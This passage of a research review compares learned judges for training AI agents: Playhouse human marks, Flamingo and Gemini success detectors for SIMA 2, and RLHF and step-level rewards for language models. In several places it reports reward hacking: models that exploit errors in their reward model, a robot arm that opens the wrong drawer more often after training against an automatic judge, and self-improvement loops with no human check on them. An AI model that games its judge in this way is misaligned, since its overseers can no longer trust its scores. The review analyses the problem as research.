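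They turned each judgment into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The procedure was as follows:

1. Human raters watch an episode, decide whether the agent succeeded, and note when.
2. Software cuts the episode into clips of about seven seconds and keeps eight images from each. The correct answer is "yes" if the agent has succeeded by the end of the clip.
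3. Training adjusts the parts of Flamingo that process images and connect them to text, but leaves its language layers unchanged.
4. To judge a new episode, Flamingo answers the question for each clip. The episode passes if any answer is "yes".

The training data contained 546,887 episodes, cut into about 1.4 million clips. All the instructions involved moving around or handling objects. The purpose-built model learned from the same episodes but, like its 2020 predecessor, received 32 images from the whole attempt. These are the balanced accuracies:

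| Test episodes | Purpose-built model | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes from the same collection | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, unfamiliar tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters scored about 88%. The second row is encouraging because the 2020 model, which was trained only on data from people, struggled to judge agents. The later models learned from many agents' attempts and judged new agents almost as well as people did. The comparison isn't exact, since the later models also had far more data and different tasks.

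Unfamiliar tasks were much harder. The training data included requests to arrange objects in an arc or a triangle, but one test task was to arrange them in a square. Another was to hit a candle with a pillow, though the word "hit" never appeared in training. The purpose-built model did no better than guessing, and Flamingo's accuracy was only about a quarter of the way from guessing to human accuracy.

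Flamingo's general knowledge was also not enough by itself. Without training on rated Playhouse episodes, its accuracy was close to chance.

The rule for combining clips also has weaknesses, because an episode passes if even one clip is judged successful. If Flamingo wrongly outputs "yes" for 5% of clips, and its errors are independent, a failed episode of three clips has a 14% chance of passing. An agent can also pass after putting a duck on the shelf and knocking it off again, whereas the IBT model should lower the utility when the duck falls.

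Du and colleagues also tested Flamingo on a robot arm that inserted and removed gears. Purpose-built models were more accurate under the usual conditions, at 97–99% against Flamingo's 82–96%. With a camera on the other side, their accuracy fell to 51–86%, while Flamingo's was 76–91%. Flamingo's broader training therefore helped with unfamiliar views as well as words.

In one experiment, Du and colleagues used each type of model to remove failed human demonstrations before behavioural cloning. The resulting robots inserted a large gear in 30% of 100 attempts with Flamingo's selection and 33% with the purpose-built model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a mild test of the models' errors, since the demonstrators weren't trying to earn a high score. Du and colleagues warned that researchers needed to study the effects of false positives and false negatives before using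 such a model as a reward. Flamingo also required a lot of computation, which made it hard to use for scoring an agent during training.

### Gemini as task setter and judge

In 2020, the team let its best agent play both setter and solver. Raters judged both roles successful in 40% of these episodes, and the team suggested adding an automatic judge so that agents could practise with each other. *SIMA 2* describes a similar system, in which one Gemini model sets tasks, the SIMA 2 agent attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the attempts.

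The learned setters of 2022 imitated people, but Gemini follows a written prompt. Researchers can ask it to concentrate on crafting or building, for instance, without recording any new human instructions. The scoring model also works from a prompt:

1. It receives a video of the attempt and the instruction.
2. It gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100 according to a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions.
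3. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the improved agent then produces more.

People compared pairs of attempts at the same task, and the researchers adjusted the rubric in Gemini's prompt until its scores agreed with these preferences on a small dataset. In the Playhouse, by contrast, five million human marks had trained the reward model's parameters directly.

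People still did much of the other work. They recorded gameplay, partly in pairs of setters and solvers, and suggested most of the tasks for an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, in which programs checked the results. Five people rated each video from the tests that no program could score. DeepMind used Gemini's scores as the reward only in the later self-improvement experiments.

Gemini can be useful as a judge even though it plays the games poorly, because a judge can recognise that a campfire is out without knowing which keys to press to put it out. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro completed only 7% of tasks when it controlled the games itself.

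### Self-improvement in ASKA and Genie 3

The first experiment used ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from the agent's earlier training. The researchers chose a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At first the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

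The comparison with people is less impressive because the same model provided the agent's reward and scored the final test, so the agent, unlike the people, had practised for the rubric. A person who looked around before completing a task could lose points for unnecessary actions, so the agent could have a higher average without completing more tasks.

A second experiment in ASKA, in which Gemini set the tasks as well as scoring them, provides better evidence. With focused practice, the agent learned, for example, to use a crafting menu that differed from those in the training games. People then instructed the agent through the game's technology tree, in which players have to make some things before they can build others. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than before the practice. The game itself determines whether there is a shelter, so this progress can't be a mistake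 in Gemini's scoring.

The researchers also used Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes from a text description or an image. The agent practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

The agent had therefore learned something that carried over to new surroundings. But Gemini scored both sets of tasks, so the same errors could have raised both sets of scores, as with the Playhouse reward curves. A program can't easily check the scores, because a generated scene doesn't come with a list of objects and their positions.

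### Self-improvement research in 2026

The supply of practice worlds has continued to grow. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presented a successor to Genie 3 with more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Such progress makes general-purpose judges more valuable, because nobody can write scoring programs for an unlimited number of generated worlds.

Besides scoring attempts, a model that watches them can help improve the system. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash writes a program for each task, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 analyses videos of simulated attempts and revises the code that the system uses to act. Over 15 rounds, successes rose from 63 to 209 out of 220.

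The largest gain, from 43% to 74%, came between the third and fourth rounds. The system had been requesting observations repeatedly, and a new prompt encouraged it to act on the information it already had. A score of 30 out of 100 would have shown that something was wrong, but not what to change. Playhouse marks are more informative than a single score because they show when a mistake happened, though they don't explain why.

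*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) is a benchmark for self-improvement across many games. Agents can practise freely in a Game Boy game, but they get no demonstrations, instructions for the game or game-specific rewards, so they need some way of judging their own practice. In the test, they start at a particular moment of play and have to carry out a written task. Their performance can show whether the practice was useful.

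### Wider coverage and fewer human checks

The main benefit of a general-purpose judge is that it can score new kinds of task without new ratings. The purpose-built Playhouse model couldn't judge unfamiliar instructions, even with more than half a million rated episodes. After researchers adjusted a prompt on a small set of comparisons, Gemini's scores helped SIMA 2 learn to find rain collectors and use workshop menus. Researchers can also change what counts as good behaviour more easily. To penalise detours, they can add a sentence to the rubric, whereas the Playhouse team would have had to write new guidelines and collect new marks.

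SIMA 2's self-improvement has no regular step in which people judge the agent's new behaviour. In the tower experiment, the second round of human marks could reveal tricks that the first reward model had wrongly rewarded. If SIMA 2 finds a trick that Gemini scores highly, further practice will strengthen it. Luo and colleagues observed this with their robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer more often after training against an automatic judge.

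The task setter, the agent and the judge are all based on Gemini, which may make such errors harder to notice. If Gemini tends to mistake one kind of container for another, the agent may go to the wrong one and the judge may pass the attempt. Human raters make mistakes too, but different people often make different ones. If each rater were right 88% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority of five would be right about 99% of the time. Asking the same model five times would help much less, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

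Checking the judge would take far fewer human ratings than training the reward model took in the Playhouse. People could rate 400 randomly chosen attempts from before a round of practice and 400 from after it, which would measure the change in the true success rate to within about seven percentage points. Even with five ratings per attempt, this would take 4,000 ratings. Researchers could also compare the ratings with Gemini's scores to see whether Gemini passed a larger share of failed attempts after the practice than before.

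## Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models

Most people know reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from chatbots. DeepMind published its Playhouse results on 21 November 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but language researchers had already run the whole procedure on text two years earlier. The Playhouse team's contribution was to collect and model human judgments of moments within an episode. Around the same time, other researchers were developing similar feedback for mathematical reasoning.

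### Who came first

Reward models trained on preferences first worked with neural-network agents in games and simulated robotics. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (June 2017) reported that agents starting with no skills learned Atari games and robot movements from 30 minutes to five hours of human comparisons.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, November 2018) added imitation to learning from preferences. The agents first copied recorded human play. Then, in repeated rounds, annotators compared clips of the agents, a reward model was trained on their choices, and the agents practised using the model's rewards. The agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random play rarely reaches anything useful, agents trained on preferences without demonstrations made no progress.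 Most of the preferences came from a program that knew the game's score, so the experiments tested the procedure more than human judgment.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019). People chose the best of four continuations of a passage, and 5,000 such choices were enough to change a model's style. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started with a model trained on human-written summaries, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that was trained only on human summaries.

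*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* appeared three months after that, in December 2020. It argued that imitation should come first and human feedback afterwards, and it left training agents directly against a learned model of human judgments to future work. Its acknowledgements thank Jan Leike and Miljan Martic, two of the researchers behind the 2017 work, for discussions.

Three language projects then published results before the Playhouse team did:

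- In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, which follows many kinds of written instruction.
- In April, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an assistant from the AI company Anthropic.
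- In September, DeepMind presented its own dialogue agent, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

The Playhouse team deserves credit for proposing in 2020 to use human feedback for almost anything a person might ask for in a room, when the language work still covered narrow tasks such as summarising a Reddit post. But the team had no results from that plan until eight months after InstructGPT. Collecting five million marks must have taken a long time, so the two projects probably overlapped and are better described as parallel than as one ahead of the other.

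There is little sign that the Playroom paper shaped the language work. Ouyang et al. cite it as research on following instructions in simulated environments, but say their method follows Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. DeepMind credits the 2017 work, notes that researchers had explored similar ideas in dialogue agents, and says the Playhouse research "adapted and expanded these ideas".

### The two pipelines part by part

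InstructGPT is a good match for the Playhouse agents because its training had nearly all the same parts:

| Part | InstructGPT | Playhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Basic competence | Pretraining on internet text, then demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | 2.94 years of recorded play between people |
| Human judgments | Rankings of four to nine answers, for about 33,000 prompts | 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes |
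| Starting point of the reward model | The model trained on demonstrations | The imitation-trained agent |
| Practice tasks | About 31,000 recorded customer prompts | Recorded human setters |
| Reward | One score for the whole answer | The change in utility at each step |
| Limits on drift | A penalty on every token, plus optional further pretraining | Continued cloning, plus a small penalty on when to speak |
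| Repeated feedback | Some, but most judgments were of models trained only on demonstrations | Two rounds, for tower building |

Pretraining is also a form of imitation, since the model learns to predict the next token that a person wrote. The model becomes broadly competent enough that a few thousand demonstrations can turn it into a usable assistant. Bai and colleagues skipped a separate demonstration stage and used a preparatory step that they compare to simple prompting. The Playhouse team could not find a similar supply of recorded play on the internet, so the agent had to learn everything from the team's own recordings. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests starting from internet-trained models in future, as SIMA 2 later did.

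Recorded tasks suit InstructGPT better than the Playhouse. Each InstructGPT training episode consists of one prompt and one answer, so it doesn't matter that the customer who wrote the prompt can't respond. In the Playhouse, the recording of the setter moves on to the next instruction regardless of what the agent has done.

Both teams trained their reward models with a Bradley-Terry loss. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together in training. The same problem could affect the Playhouse marks, because the pairs of moments around a mark overlap far more than these comparisons do.

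The InstructGPT work also reports how accurately its reward models predicted human choices, figures that are missing for the Playhouse. In one experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6%. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller did.

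### Two ways to limit drift

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drift from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *r* is the reward model's score, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. *π*<sub>0</sub> and *π* are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model give to the answer. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with *β* = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. This keeps the model near the kind of text that people have judged.

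Continued cloning has a similar purpose in the Playhouse, but it applies only to what people did in the recordings, whereas the penalty applies to whatever the language model writes. In a situation that no recording covers, only a penalty would pull the agent back towards its starting behaviour, though that behaviour might not be very good either.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried something closer to continued cloning, by mixing the original pretraining into reinforcement learning. This greatly reduced the drop in the model's performance on standard language tests but hardly changed how much labellers liked its answers. Continued imitation may likewise have helped the Playhouse agents mainly by preserving skills that seldom earned reward.

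### What repeated feedback added

The language experiments partly support the idea behind the two rounds of tower building. Ziegler and colleagues compared models trained on a fixed set of human judgments with models whose reward model was repeatedly retrained on new ones. People preferred the Reddit summaries from the model with continuing feedback 71% of the time, but continuing feedback made no difference for changes of style. Repeated rounds may therefore help less with simple Playhouse requests than they did with towers.

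Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week with fresh judgments, and people rated the results significantly better. They also tested how long a model could train before it began to exploit its reward model. They split the human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to that reward model.

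Training a separate reward model on each half of the Playhouse marks would have been an easy way to look for errors that couldn't be seen in the team's graph of rising reward. It would still have missed any error that both models shared, such as one caused by a habit common to most raters.

### Comparing answers and comparing moments

The two methods differ mainly in what people compare. A language model can answer the same prompt twice, so a person can choose between the two answers. In the Playhouse, people compare earlier and later moments of one episode.

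Two free-form Playhouse episodes differ in what the setter wanted as well as in their starting points. The starting points alone don't fully explain why the Playhouse needed another method. The clips that people compared in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* also generally began in different states, which made the choices harder to interpret, but the agents still learned. Those clips showed the same game with the same goal.

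However, the team could have created matched pairs. In the Standardised Test Suite, each agent already continued from the same point ten times, and people could have compared two of those continuations much as they compare two chatbot answers. The team's objections to repeating an interaction mainly concern robots and long exchanges, not a single short instruction in a simulator. The stronger reason for using marks is that they also work when a situation can't be repeated. The team suggested that the method might even apply to real-world videos.

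Marks and comparisons also provide different information. If an agent builds a neat tower in one attempt and a crooked one in another, a person can prefer the neat one, while both might get the same positive marks. Marks show where an attempt went wrong, but this matters less for short texts. Stiennon and colleagues gave a single reward at the end of each summary of under 48 tokens, whereas a typical Playhouse instruction takes more than a thousand movement actions.

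Comparisons have their own biases. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models learned to write longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over the one trained without feedback. Playhouse raters could also have favored superficial features, such as quick or decisive movement, but the team did not report testing for this.

### Marking mistakes in mathematical reasoning

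In the same month as the Playhouse results, another DeepMind group published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which used a similar kind of feedback on text. Annotators read a language model's solutions to school maths problems and marked the first major mistake in each. The steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. A reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution was still correct.

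The reward model for maths solutions, like the Playhouse one, judges an attempt from everything that has happened so far. But a Playhouse agent can drop a duck, pick it up again and earn a positive mark, while a maths solution stays "incorrect" after its first major mistake. Each line of a maths solution also counts as a step and has a label, whereas most moments in a Playhouse episode have no mark.

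The step labels made surprisingly little difference. Uesato and colleagues compared this reward model with one that had learned only from whether final answers were right. These were the results for language models trained by reinforcement learning against each of them:

| Reward model learned from | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
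| Final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The reward model trained on final answers also learned to judge the steps. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. The researchers warn that this may be specific to their problems. In simple arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, which probably makes it easy to learn to recognize bad steps from final answers alone.

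Rewarding correct answers without a reward model worked less well. A language model given only five worked examples, then rewarded for correct final answers, used faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the solutions that reached the correct answer.

Step labels were more useful on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style maths problems. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these to score the whole solution:

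$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each 0.98, gives a score of 0.82. If one probability drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, and no later step can raise it. A Playhouse utility can recover after a mistake because it rises and falls with the human marks.

Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of the test problems by generating many solutions to each and choosing the one their step-based reward model scored highest. On a separate set of recent exam questions, they solved 72.9% with this model and 63.8% with one trained on final answers. They used a more capable language model, far more feedback and harder problems than the DeepMind group did, and any of these differences could explain why they found a larger benefit.

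OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, describes its method as rewarding each correct step. But the researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning and used the reward model only to pick among finished solutions, so the language model had no chance to learn how to exploit it. The work is therefore not direct evidence for training against step rewards, as DeepMind did with the Playhouse agents.

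The maths researchers also selected solutions for labelling that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the reward model must have missed a mistake in each. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of the human labellers, a similar strategy made labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The Playhouse team could have looked for attempts that the reward model scored highly but people had judged failures, and sent those to raters for marking. Many would probably have been near misses, such as fetching a duck of the wrong colour. Finding them would have taken more work than in maths, where a program can identify wrong answers.

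### Step rewards from outcomes

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers now often estimate them from results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes methods that do this with value and advantage functions. For example, suppose a model finishes a half-written solution eight times and gets the right answer in six, a success rate of 0.75. After one more step, only two of eight continuations succeed, a rate of 0.25. That step lowered the chance of success by 0.5:

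$$A = V(\text{after the step}) - V(\text{before the step})$$

The Playhouse reward has the same form, with the utility *U* in place of the success rate *V*. *U* reflects what raters approved of, while *V* measures how often the task succeeds. *V* should therefore rise after a necessary step that temporarily undoes progress, such as clearing a shelf, even if raters mark that step as a mistake. Estimating *V* this way in the Playhouse would have required restarting episodes from the middle many times and reliably judging whether each one succeeded.

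Single steps are harder to judge in agent tasks than in maths. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an individual action is often not clear-cut, so researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. *PRO-Step* (2026) deals with systems that alternate between reasoning and retrieving text, where each step has to be both logical and supported by the retrieved text. Most research on step rewards still concerns formal reasoning, where correctness is easier to check.

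Methods that give step-by-step feedback resemble the Playhouse reward but seem to have a separate origin. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and *VeriGate* (2026) both trace such feedback to work by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues.

### Human preferences and automatic checks in 2026

When a program can check an answer, as in maths problems with known answers, researchers can use the result as the reward instead of a model of human preferences. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that learned step judges bring back problems that such checks had removed, because a model can exploit these judges and it is hard to see why they give a particular score. *VeriGate* also warns against relying on these judges as the main reward.

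Researchers still train models to judge individual reasoning steps, but the labels increasingly come from programs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, software that checks formal proofs, to label proof steps, then trains a network on those labels to judge proofs written in ordinary language. Human labels are still used too. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 step labels, after removing duplicates, with labels based on final answers.

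Automatic checks have similar limits in language models and in the Playhouse. A check of the final answer passes a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, much as the one-metre rule passed a player who carried the ball past the box. Many requests also have no answer to check. In the InstructGPT data from 2022, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

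Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people's intuitions are easy to express as judgments but hard to program. The request "Put the ball close to the box" is an example. A proof checker can't decide what "close" means to the speaker, so an agent practising this request needs a reward from people or from a model that predicts their judgments.
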